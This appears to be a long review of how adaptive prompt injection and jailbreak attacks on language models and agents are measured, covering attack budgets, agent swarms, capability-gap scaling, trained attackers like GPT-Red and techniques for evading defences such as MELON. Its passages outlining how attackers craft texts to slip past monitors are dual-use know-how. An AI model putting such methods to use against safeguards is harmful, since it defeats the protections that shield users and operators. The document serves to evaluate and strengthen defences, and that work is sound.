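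The effect of knowing the defence is easier to isolate in a test of MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as caused by planted text. When the model that wrote the attacks knew nothing of this design, the attacks succeeded in 76% of scenarios. After Nasr and colleagues described the design to it, the model soon found texts that took effect only in the run with the user's real request, and the success rate rose to 95%. Most of the success therefore came without knowledge of the defence, but adding that knowledge made attacks succeed in about four-fifths of the remaining scenarios.

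Early results from a feedback-driven attack can also be misleading. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attacker scored poorly at first because the defence caught its simple attempts. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defence. Someone who had stopped the test early, or extrapolated smoothly from the early scores, would have predicted that the attack would fail.

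### People against the search

The search and the contest shared 29 scenarios. At least one person broke each of them, while the search broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues take this as a reason to keep using human testers, but they note that the comparison sets hundreds of people against a single run of the search, whose results vary greatly between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

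The contest also shows that a defence can make each attempt much less likely to succeed without protecting the task. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so people still broke the scenario. These percentages are rough measures of difficulty, because the contest rewarded short attacks and participants often resubmitted a working text in a shorter form.

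### How a small budget flatters a defence

A weak test can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence when the attack method stays the same. Suppose a defence cuts an attack's chance of success from 1% to 0.05% per attempt on every task. With 100 attempts per task, the attack breaks 63% of tasks without the defence and only 5% with it. With 10,000 attempts, it breaks over 99% in both cases. The attacker needs about 20 times as many attempts to get past the defence, but a tester who stopped at 100 might think the defence blocked the attack almost completely.

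Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin measured this effect on a search engine's ranking model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). The attacker made crude edits to an irrelevant passage, such as swapping letters or repeating words, until the model ranked it first out of 8.8 million passages for a query. The researchers compared an ordinary model with one they had trained against such edits.

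| Attack budget | Success without training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 64 edited versions per step | 72% | 9% |
| 512 steps, 256 edited versions per step | nearly 100% | 78% |

The larger budget allows 16 times as many edited versions in total. With the small budget, training seemed to prevent seven-eighths of the successful attacks, but with the large one it prevented about a fifth. Training still slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of steps from 63 to 263, with each failed attack counted as the full 512 steps.

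Tamber and colleagues did not design a new attack for the trained model, so these results show only the danger of stopping too soon. A different attack, which used the model's gradients to choose the edits, succeeded every time both before and after the same training. The training only raised the average number of steps it needed from 16 to 24. These models rank text and do not generate it, so the percentages can't be carried over to chatbots, but the arithmetic applies to any defence that makes success rarer without making it impossible.

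### Adaptive tests of agents in 2026

More recent tests of agent defences show the same pattern with smaller gaps. The benchmark in *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites injections for each defence with a small query budget. PIGuard blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini agents, but the rewritten injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% for PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had been among the best defences in static tests. It attributes the failures partly to defences that judge each piece of incoming text separately instead of checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task.

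In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind went much further, using 16 copies of a model in eight teams. The copies shared notes, looked at each other's best attempts and made up to 320 attempts in total at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they tried to make an agent use a tool unrelated to the user's request. An attack succeeded only if the agent called that tool with almost exactly the right details, which leaves little room for false alarms.

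Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest target, failed in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full budget when the attacker was another copy of the same model. That share was still rising steeply when the budget ran out, so 34% is not an upper limit. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed in 95% to 99% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

Another experiment varied what the attacker could remember. Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with 150 attempts per scenario, starting with no list of known techniques. It succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started afresh each time, but in 95% when it could save the techniques that worked and use them in later scenarios. With a list prepared in advance against an older Gemini model, it succeeded in only 66%. This suggests that the attacker gained mainly by learning about the particular target.

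An attacker that learns in this way draws on more attempts than its stated budget includes. By the last scenario, it has a list of techniques from the previous 99 and the benefit of thousands of earlier attempts, even though the report gives its budget as 150. The formulas for repeated attempts do not account for this because they treat each task separately. Testers comparing two attackers with memory should therefore also state the total number of attempts and the order of the tasks.

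### What developers report

Static tests remain useful to developers partly because they are easy to repeat, but they can reveal fewer failures as models improve. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that participants in the public prompt injection contest that CAISI analysed broke all 13 models. According to Kurakin and colleagues, replayed attacks from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Replaying these attacks is a static test, however creative the attacks were. The swarm's results on Gemini 4 Argon show that a model can resist almost every attack in a static test and still fail many times under a new attack, at least in the swarm's more permissive conditions.

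Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. It later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on that benchmark. If this benchmark also replays earlier attacks, the results are evidence of progress against known techniques but much weaker evidence of progress against new ones.

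Besides that benchmark, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a separate section on adaptive attackers, which covers several ways of using the model and includes a live bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. For Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this means that 0.41% of scenarios broke, the model did extremely well. But if it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, 200 attempts per scenario would break more than half of the scenarios, assuming all were equally hard.

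Results from one setting can also be a poor guide to another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

### When adaptation fails

Adaptive attacks fail in several cases. Nasr and colleagues left out one class of defence because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of the scenarios. An agent with such a defence plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside material, so planted text can't add an action to the plan. A larger attack budget would not change this, because the protection comes from the design. But the agent can no longer do jobs in which the next step depends on what it reads. The finding that all twelve defences failed therefore applies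 only to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text.

Training can also make adaptive attacks much less successful. SecurityWeek describes an attack that generates injections, discards the weak ones and develops the rest. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Rates can be lower still on newer models. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that its strongest adaptive jailbreak search succeeded on 11.5% of harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Claude Fable 5. The successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision, so adaptive attacks can plateau too.

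Nasr and colleagues believe they could break GPT-5 Mini far more often with a bigger budget, for example by running several searches in parallel. This is plausible given how much the runs vary, but they did not test it. They also found that most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that extending each run would help little.

Some defences owe part of their success to being overcautious. PIGuard held up best in the table of search results, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but also all ordinary work, so an attack success rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

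### Do permissive tests overstate the danger?

Some tests give attackers advantages that they would not have in practice. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers and other defences that normally protect Gemini models. A model misled by a planted instruction might still refuse a harmful action because it detects the harm, so they also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, such as recording some health readings when the user had asked to book a tutor. They add that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful action.

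This is a sound way to measure whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source. It is less suited to estimating how often real attackers would cause harm, because a model's ability to recognise harm also helps protect it. The 34% failure rate for Gemini 4 Argon is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an attacker could make it do something dangerous.

The same researchers also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with the outer defences on. An attacker based on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with 25 queries per scenario, while an existing open-source attack broke two. With the outer defences off, the same attacker model had broken about 89% of the researchers' own scenarios. But those scenarios had harmless goals and the attacker had 150 attempts at each, so the comparison does not show how much the outer defences contributed.

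Participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues also had the advantage of watching the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent reacts to it. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of letting the attacker see the target's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the success rate against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts was zero when the reasoning was hidden and 8% when it was visible.

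But an attacker can often get feedback by testing a public agent privately. Anyone with an account can refine an attack there and then use the finished text once on a victim. Hiding the defence's design is also weak protection, since designs can leak. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design, as is usual in computer security. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary hardware could overcome within a day offers no real security. That standard makes sense for an agent with access to bank accounts or company files. For a less valuable target, a defence that raises the cost of an attack from a few cents to a few thousand dollars may be enough.

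### Do only adaptive results count?

Static tests still produce useful results, although the evidence against relying on them is strong. A successful static attack shows that the target has a real weakness. Many attackers will reuse published texts, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks. Static results can also give some indication of adaptive ones. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defences with a static attack success rate of zero also had the two lowest rates under the adaptive search, although MELON's lead over the next best was only one percentage point.

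Static test results are also easier to compare across models, because the attack stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues complain that outsiders can reproduce almost none of the published adaptive attacks, since most researchers withhold their code or attacker models for fear of misuse. If the success rate of adaptive attacks falls from one model to the next, the newer model may be more robust, or its developer may have used a weaker attacker.

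*RAISED* (2026) argues that tests with fixed attacks and tests with adaptive attacks measure different things. The paper presents a defence for agents and claims robustness only against injections written without reference to the defended model. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but none of its attempts came close enough to success to guide the optimiser's search. They left the result out rather than report a success rate of zero, because they judged that an attack without this guidance had not really tested the defence.

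An adaptive test therefore needs evidence that the attacker could have succeeded. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard had success rates from 28% in *AutoDojo* to 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, depending on the attack and the underlying model. A developer who had run only the weaker test could have reported that the defence was moderately strong. Carlini and colleagues' advice to try an attack on a weak model applies here too. A tester can also remove the defence and see whether the attacker's success rate rises. This check would have exposed the static template's failure on GPT-5 Mini.

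## Does a more capable attacker find more failures?

A more capable attacker usually succeeds at more tasks against a given target. Capability means general ability, as measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, rather than the number of attempts or knowledge of the defence. The target's safety training and any specialised training the attacker has had can each matter more than general ability.

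### More than 600 pairings

The broadest evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), in which Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 22 attackers were open-weight models, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Safety-trained models often refuse to help with red-teaming, so the researchers first removed the attackers' safety training by retraining them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to engineering. Removing the safety training changed the scores by at most four percentage points. The attackers scored from 15% to 62%.

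Each attacker wrote prompts using up to four methods:

- PAIR, which revises a prompt after each reply from the target
- TAP, which develops several prompts at once and keeps the best
- PAP, which tries persuasion strategies from a list and ignores the replies
- Crescendo, which works towards the request over several messages

Each method made 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. A separate judge scored all the responses, and the researchers kept the most successful method's result for each pairing.

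Attackers' average success rate across the targets rose roughly linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. The rank correlation was above 0.84, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the attackers in the same order. The correlation was 0.67 for PAIR alone on a smaller set of pairings, and 0.62 on ClearHarm, a different set of requests.

Weak attackers sometimes failed to write a prompt in the required format, and the researchers counted these attempts as failed attacks. Some of the improvement at the low end of attacker capability may therefore come from following instructions better rather than writing more effective attacks.

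A more capable judge inside the attack did not have the same effect. PAIR uses a judge model to rate each attempt and guide the next one. When the researchers changed this model but kept the same attacker, ASR@25 hardly moved. A better judge helped only when the attacker had to submit a single prompt, because the judge picked a better one from the 25 attempts. A tester who can score every attempt therefore gains more from a better attacker than from a better judge inside the attack.

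The experiment also shows that a capable attacker can make a method look good. Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR with the same number of queries, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to GPT-4, a very capable attacker at the time.

### The capability gap

For any single target, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. It depends on the capability gap, which compares the attacker's score with the target's. Panfilov and colleagues first convert each score s into log-odds:

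logit(s) = ln[s / (1 − s)]

This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 89% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 20% to 30%. The gap δ is the difference between the two:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The predicted success rate is then

ASR@25 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(kδ + b)))

The constant k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b sets how easy the target is to break when the two scores are equal. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each target.

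For example, the strongest attacker, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 62%, and the target Llama-3.1-8B scored 41%. Their log-odds are 0.49 and −0.36, so δ is 0.85. The fitted values for this target are k = 1.45 and b = −0.43, so kδ + b is 0.81 and the predicted success rate is 69%. For Vicuna-7B, a weak attacker that scored 21%, δ is −0.96 and the predicted rate drops to 14%.

The same calculation for three other targets gives very different levels:

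| Target | MMLU-Pro score | k | b | Predicted success, weak attacker (21%) | Predicted success, strong attacker (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 1.18 | −4.15 | 2% | 12% |
| Vicuna-7B | 22% | 1.42 | 0.16 | 52% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 1.45 | −0.43 | 14% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 2.05 | 2.83 | 27% | 94% |

In every row, the stronger attacker breaks more tasks. The fitted k was positive for all the targets the researchers list. This is good evidence that stronger attackers tend to succeed more often, but weaker evidence that a tester can rely on this in a particular case. On average, the curves explained about 60% of the variation in success rates on a target, so the weaker of two attackers with similar scores could easily have the higher success rate. Some of the remaining variation is chance, since a success rate measured on 50 requests has a standard error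 of up to seven percentage points.

The average across many targets can be close to a straight line even though each target follows a sigmoid, because some targets are harder than others and their sigmoids are steepest at different attacker scores. A tester with only one target should expect the sigmoid. If that target is very easy or very hard for the current attacker, a moderately better attacker will find few additional failures.

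### What the score leaves out

The table also shows the main weakness of using the capability gap to explain attack success. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B have almost the same MMLU-Pro score, but the strong attacker is predicted to succeed on 12% of tasks against Llama-2-7B and 93% against Vicuna-7B. Qwen2.5-72B is far more capable than Llama-2-7B, yet much easier to break. The likely reason is safety training, which developers can increase or neglect whatever the model's general ability.

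Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were harder to break across most of their targets, and that attack success fell quickly once a target's score passed that of the best attacker. This result excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted. The curve also fits these models poorly, so the 12% for Llama-2-7B is only a rough estimate.

Developers may also have improved their safety training as their models became more capable. A target model from 2025 would then be harder to break than one from 2023 for two reasons, and comparing different models cannot separate them. A cleaner test would be to give copies of a single model different amounts of safety training, then use the same attackers against each copy.

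When attacker and target have equal capability scores, the median curve across targets predicts a 67% success rate within 25 attempts. In a newer test, Kurakin and colleagues used copies of Gemini 4 Argon to attack the same model, and the attacks succeeded in 34% of scenarios with up to 320 attempts. The difference suggests how much safety training can matter. The comparison is loose because the newer test used prompt injections instead of jailbreaks, but equal capability clearly does not imply a particular success rate.

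MMLU-Pro is also an indirect measure of the ability to attack. Attack success correlated most strongly with scores in social sciences and related subjects, such as psychology, health and philosophy, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues infer that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because all the correlations were high, and a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others. The four methods also tell the attacker to imitate human tactics such as role-play and emotional appeals. An optimisation attack like GCG might depend on different abilities.

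### A forecast for human testers

If success depends on the gap, any attacker who stays the same will find fewer failures as the targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues apply this to people. They assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and use the median curve, with k = 1.5 and b = 0.7 in the notation above. (They give b as −0.7 because their version of the formula subtracts it.)

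On this curve, the human breaks 67% of tasks when the target also scores 89.8%. The rate falls to 39% when the target scores 95% and 13% when it scores 98%. Most of the predicted decline therefore happens in the last ten points of the test, where a few questions with incorrect answer keys could noticeably change the result.

The forecast also extends the curve well beyond the data, since no attacker in the study scored above 62%. The curve fitted some of the most capable targets poorly, explaining 29% of the variation in success rates on OpenAI's o3 and 31% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80% on several smaller models.

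A more basic problem is that human attackers' abilities change. Panfilov and colleagues note that a human who finds a trick on one request will reuse it on others, which their automated attackers did not do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an account of a month-long public contest, warns that o3's success rate may be too high because the organisers added that model late. By then, the contestants had presumably learned what worked on the other models. People can also use a language model to write or improve their attacks, so an unaided human's score is a poor guide to how well the two would do together.

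Automated attackers can improve too. OpenAI trains its frontier models as attackers partly because each new generation starts with better reasoning and planning. If attacker and target improve together, the gap between them stays constant and the curve predicts no decline in attack success. A developer who tests every new model with the same attacker could therefore report falling success rates while an up-to-date attacker breaks as many tasks as before. A model already in use can also become easier to break when a stronger open-weight model is released, because its attackers gain a better tool. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their existing systems after such a release.

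### People against programs

Direct comparisons between people and programs do not consistently favour either. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where users solve puzzles by getting a protected model to reveal a secret. The site checks the secret itself, so the results don't include false alarms from a judge. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

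The automated sessions were also far longer, averaging 472.5 attempts compared with 8.0 for the manual ones. An advantage of 22 percentage points looks modest given 59 times as many attempts per session, and it may reflect persistence more than the quality of the attacks. Only about 2% of all individual attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

Whether a session was classified as automated or manual depended partly on its length. The researchers initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier to label the rest, and its most important feature was the number of requests. Someone who gave up after three attempts by hand therefore counts as a manual failure, while a long manual session could be classified as automated.

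The comparison also depends on which users chose to automate, and on which puzzles. A user who can write an attack program is probably more skilled than the average visitor, and few would write one for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. The automated success rate was higher on 25 of the 30 puzzles, though on some of these only one or two automated attacks succeeded, so the choice of puzzles does not explain the whole difference. The hardest puzzle drew 55,201 attempts from 311 users, 14 of whom succeeded.

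Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and then use programs to try many variations on them. Their figures do not establish that this is best, because users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of puzzles, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. The lower figure does not show that mixing is worse, though, because users may have combined the two when a puzzle proved difficult.

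Nasr and colleagues explain why such comparisons are difficult. Entrants in an open contest range from experts to beginners who send the same text repeatedly, so the average entrant's results are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Success per attempt is also a poor measure, because a program may make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few. In their own contest, hundreds of people together broke every scenario, including those that an automated search failed to break.

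In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* reported the opposite result. GPT-Red is a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. On a copy of a public prompt injection contest, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers broke it in 13%. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios or goals.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the announcement does not state how many attempts, hours or people were on each side. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) appears to describe the same contest. Entrants could test an attack privately as often as they liked and see how the agent responded before submitting it for judging, so a count of submissions would leave out most of that work. Entrants also chose among many anonymous models, so any given model may not have faced a determined attack from the best entrants.

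The two contests differ in their targets, their incentives and the programs they used, so they don't show that automated attackers overtook people between 2025 and 2026. A fair test would give people and automated attackers the same target and scenarios, and report their results at equal cost and at equal elapsed time. Reporting the best few people separately would also help, since a developer hiring red-teamers would not choose entrants at random.

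### When the target reasons for longer

Computation can also help defend the target model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, without any training against those attacks. In many cases the share of responses on which an attack succeeded approached zero, although there were important exceptions.

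A few months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that the benefit extended to smaller open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But they also found that longer reasoning consistently makes a model less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate steps.

If each reasoning step had a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, a chain of 100 steps would contain it about 10% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about 63% of the time. The harmful content would still be in the chain even if the final answer were harmless, so a judge that reads only the final answer and one that reads everything could disagree about whether longer reasoning helps.

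*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that longer reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust. It argues that this is because a model can apply its safety rules only to attacks that resemble its training data. Extra reasoning then gives the model more chances to apply rules it can already follow, but does little for a model that cannot follow them. Reasoning would therefore supplement safety training rather than replace it.

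The target's reasoning budget is therefore part of what is being tested. Suppose a tester switches to an attacker that would double the chance of success per attempt, but the developer also lengthens the target's reasoning, which halves that chance. The tester will see no change and may conclude that the new attacker is no better. Comparing attackers requires the same reasoning setting for each, and a result at one setting may not apply to a product that uses another. Longer reasoning also adds to the provider's costs but not the attacker's, usually on ordinary requests as well as attacks.

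### Attackers trained to attack

Specialised training can make an attacker much more successful without a comparable rise in its general ability. Most such attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the target model fail.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measured how much training improved Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, as an attacker. On the kinds of goals it had practised, its attack success rate rose from 34% to 85%. On new kinds of goals, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%, and training did not automatically make the attacks more varied. The trained and untrained versions both scored zero on some of the new goals because the program that turned those goals into prompts had changed them too much, so the test probably understates what the attackers could do on them.

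These gains are a problem for the capability-gap curve because it predicts success from a general test score. Panfilov and colleagues list this as a limitation, but add that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters jailbreaking much larger models. It also cites a 97% success rate from *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), in which four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacked other models over several messages. Those four were general-purpose models, so general ability is evidently enough against some targets. But the overall percentage does not show whether the more capable of the four did better.

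OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing their original task. The training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on ten new scenarios in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to attack, and it used less text.

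GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulation of the machine, then used them on the machine itself. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had broken nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, but only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacker was the same, the drop must come from the target. As with replayed attacks, the result is much weaker evidence about new attackers. The 0.05% is also a success rate per attempt. If every scenario were equally hard, 1,000 attempts at each would break 39% of them.

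Attackers can be hard to train because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If an untrained attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a training run of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no successes. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, failed against frontier models for this reason. Both had methods for learning from rare successes, but those methods need at least a few successes to work. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports better results with reinforcement learning on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, where even simple fixed templates sometimes worked.

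More training may achieve nothing until the attacker can occasionally break the target, and then help a great deal. RL-Hammer tries to solve this problem by training the attacker on an undefended model and a defended one together. GPT-Red probably benefited in a similar way, because its defenders became robust only gradually. Language model agents can also improve the attack method itself. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that designed algorithms which outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

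## Do more successful attacks mean more kinds of failure?

If the attack stays the same, more successes usually reveal more kinds of failure, but each new kind tends to take longer to find than the one before. Comparisons between different attackers are less predictable. In two recent experiments, the attacker that succeeded more often found far fewer kinds of failure.

### How new kinds accumulate

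Suppose a target has S kinds of failure and each attempt reveals kind i with probability p(i). If the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives each kind's chance of appearing at least once in n attempts. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of kinds found:

K(n) = [1 − (1 − p(1))^n] + [1 − (1 − p(2))^n] + … + [1 − (1 − p(S))^n]

More attempts with the same attack can't lower the number of kinds of failure found, just as they can't lower the number of broken tasks. But while a tester can make 100 attempts at each task on a list, there is no list of undiscovered kinds of failure to spread attempts across, so most successes are of the common kinds.

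For example, suppose 20% of attempts succeed, and half of the successes produce the most common kind of failure, a quarter produce the second most common, an eighth produce the third, and so on.

| Attempts | Expected successes | Expected kinds found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 11.3 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts produces ten times as many successful attacks but only about three new kinds of failure. New kinds appear this slowly because some are so much rarer than others. If there were ten kinds and each appeared in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts would find nearly nine of them.

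### How likely is the next success to be new?

A tester doesn't know the probabilities in the formula, but can still estimate how much the search is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only two counts:

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (successes so far)

If a tester has 200 successes and has seen four kinds exactly once, the estimate is 4/200, or 2%.

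Let q(i) be the share of successes that are of kind i. After n successes, the chance that the next one is the first of its kind is the sum, over all kinds, of q(i)(1 − q(i))^n. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in those n successes is the sum of n q(i)(1 − q(i))^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives almost the same expression, so the number of kinds seen once, divided by n, estimates the combined share of the unseen kinds.

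At 2%, the tester would need about 50 more successes, on average, to find a new kind. If one attempt in five succeeds, that is about 250 attempts. The estimate doesn't show how many kinds remain, because a 2% chance could come from one kind that makes up 2% of successes or from 200 kinds that each make up 0.01%. It is also sensitive to labelling, so if one of the four kinds seen once is a mislabelled example of a common kind, the estimate falls to 1.5%.

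More importantly, the estimate applies only to the attack that produced the successes. If an attacker succeeds 200 times with a single technique, no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even if a dozen other techniques would work on the same target.

### What software testing suggests

Software testers have measured bug discovery on a much larger scale through fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs to make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same known bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, the number of machines had to grow exponentially, perhaps doubling for each new bug.

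Böhme and Falk simulated larger numbers of machines by taking records from single machines and dividing all the times by two, four and so on. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly, so real runs would need more computing. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that shared nothing did not do much better than 32 simple fuzzers that learned nothing from earlier inputs.

They explain this with the formula for K(n). If a few bugs are common and many are very rare, each doubling of the inputs adds roughly the same number of bugs, as in the table above. The rule fails if all bugs are equally likely or only one is left. With one bug left, doubling the machines at first nearly doubles the chance of finding it.

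The rule also didn't hold exactly in their own data. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, progress unexpectedly sped up, and a three-month run showed two phases of steady growth. A flat stretch in a discovery curve may therefore not last.

The analogy with red-teaming is closest when an attacker keeps sampling from the same mixture of techniques, some of which rarely work. It is weaker for attackers that learn. The fuzzers in the study keep any input that reaches new code and build on it, which steers them towards unexplored parts of the program. Many automated attackers instead build on whatever has succeeded, which makes rare kinds of failure even rarer in their results. They could therefore find new kinds even more slowly than the fuzzing results suggest.

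An attacker can also use better search methods. Practitioners who discussed the findings with Böhme and Falk argued for better fuzzers rather than more machines, and one noted that better methods can reduce the effort needed to reach new code by orders of magnitude. For language models, one such method is to work through a list of known techniques.

### Two strategies with the same number of attempts

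Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, released in November 2026, to do this for prompt injection. Its taxonomy sorts injections by how the text is constructed, into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The researchers compared two strategies on AgentDojo against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. The sweep strategy writes an injection for each sub-technique, then makes three new versions of each one that fails. The rewriting strategy starts from a strong injection supplied with the benchmark and keeps revising it.

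With up to 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting broke 67.0% of the scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. But rewriting succeeded with only 20 of the 34 techniques, compared with 31 for the sweep. All 20 had appeared by the hundredth attempt, so rewriting's later attempts broke more scenarios without adding a technique. The sweep found 24 techniques in its first hundred attempts and seven more after that. About 99% of rewriting's successes kept a technique from the original injection.

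An attacker with more successes has more chances to use a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also calculated the average number of techniques each attacker would use in a random 98 of its successes. The next table includes two attackers prepared in advance. PIMiner compiles a library of strategies before the attack, and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* was trained by reinforcement learning. Each row uses that attacker's longest run, which was 601 attempts for rewriting.

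| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques in all successes (of 34) | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 20.4 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 87.4% | 21 | 16.5 |

In equal samples, the sweep's lead over rewriting falls from 11 techniques to eight, and its lead over PIMiner falls from nine to 2.5. The order reverses in very small samples, and on AgentDojo the sweep took the lead only from about 60 successes. On another benchmark, where the researchers could compare only eight successes per attacker, PIMiner's successes contained 16.9 techniques and the sweep's 8.8. PIMiner's count rose faster at first because each of its injections combined about five techniques, while each AutoPI injection used fewer than two. Comparing equal samples is fairer than comparing raw totals, but the ranking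 may still depend on the sample size.

A higher success rate doesn't always mean less variety. On the second benchmark, the same starting injection broke none of the 41 scenarios. Rewriting it broke 12, while the sweep broke 14 and its successes covered more classes. On AgentDojo, the two strategies together broke 70.6% of the scenarios with 32 techniques, but this took two runs.

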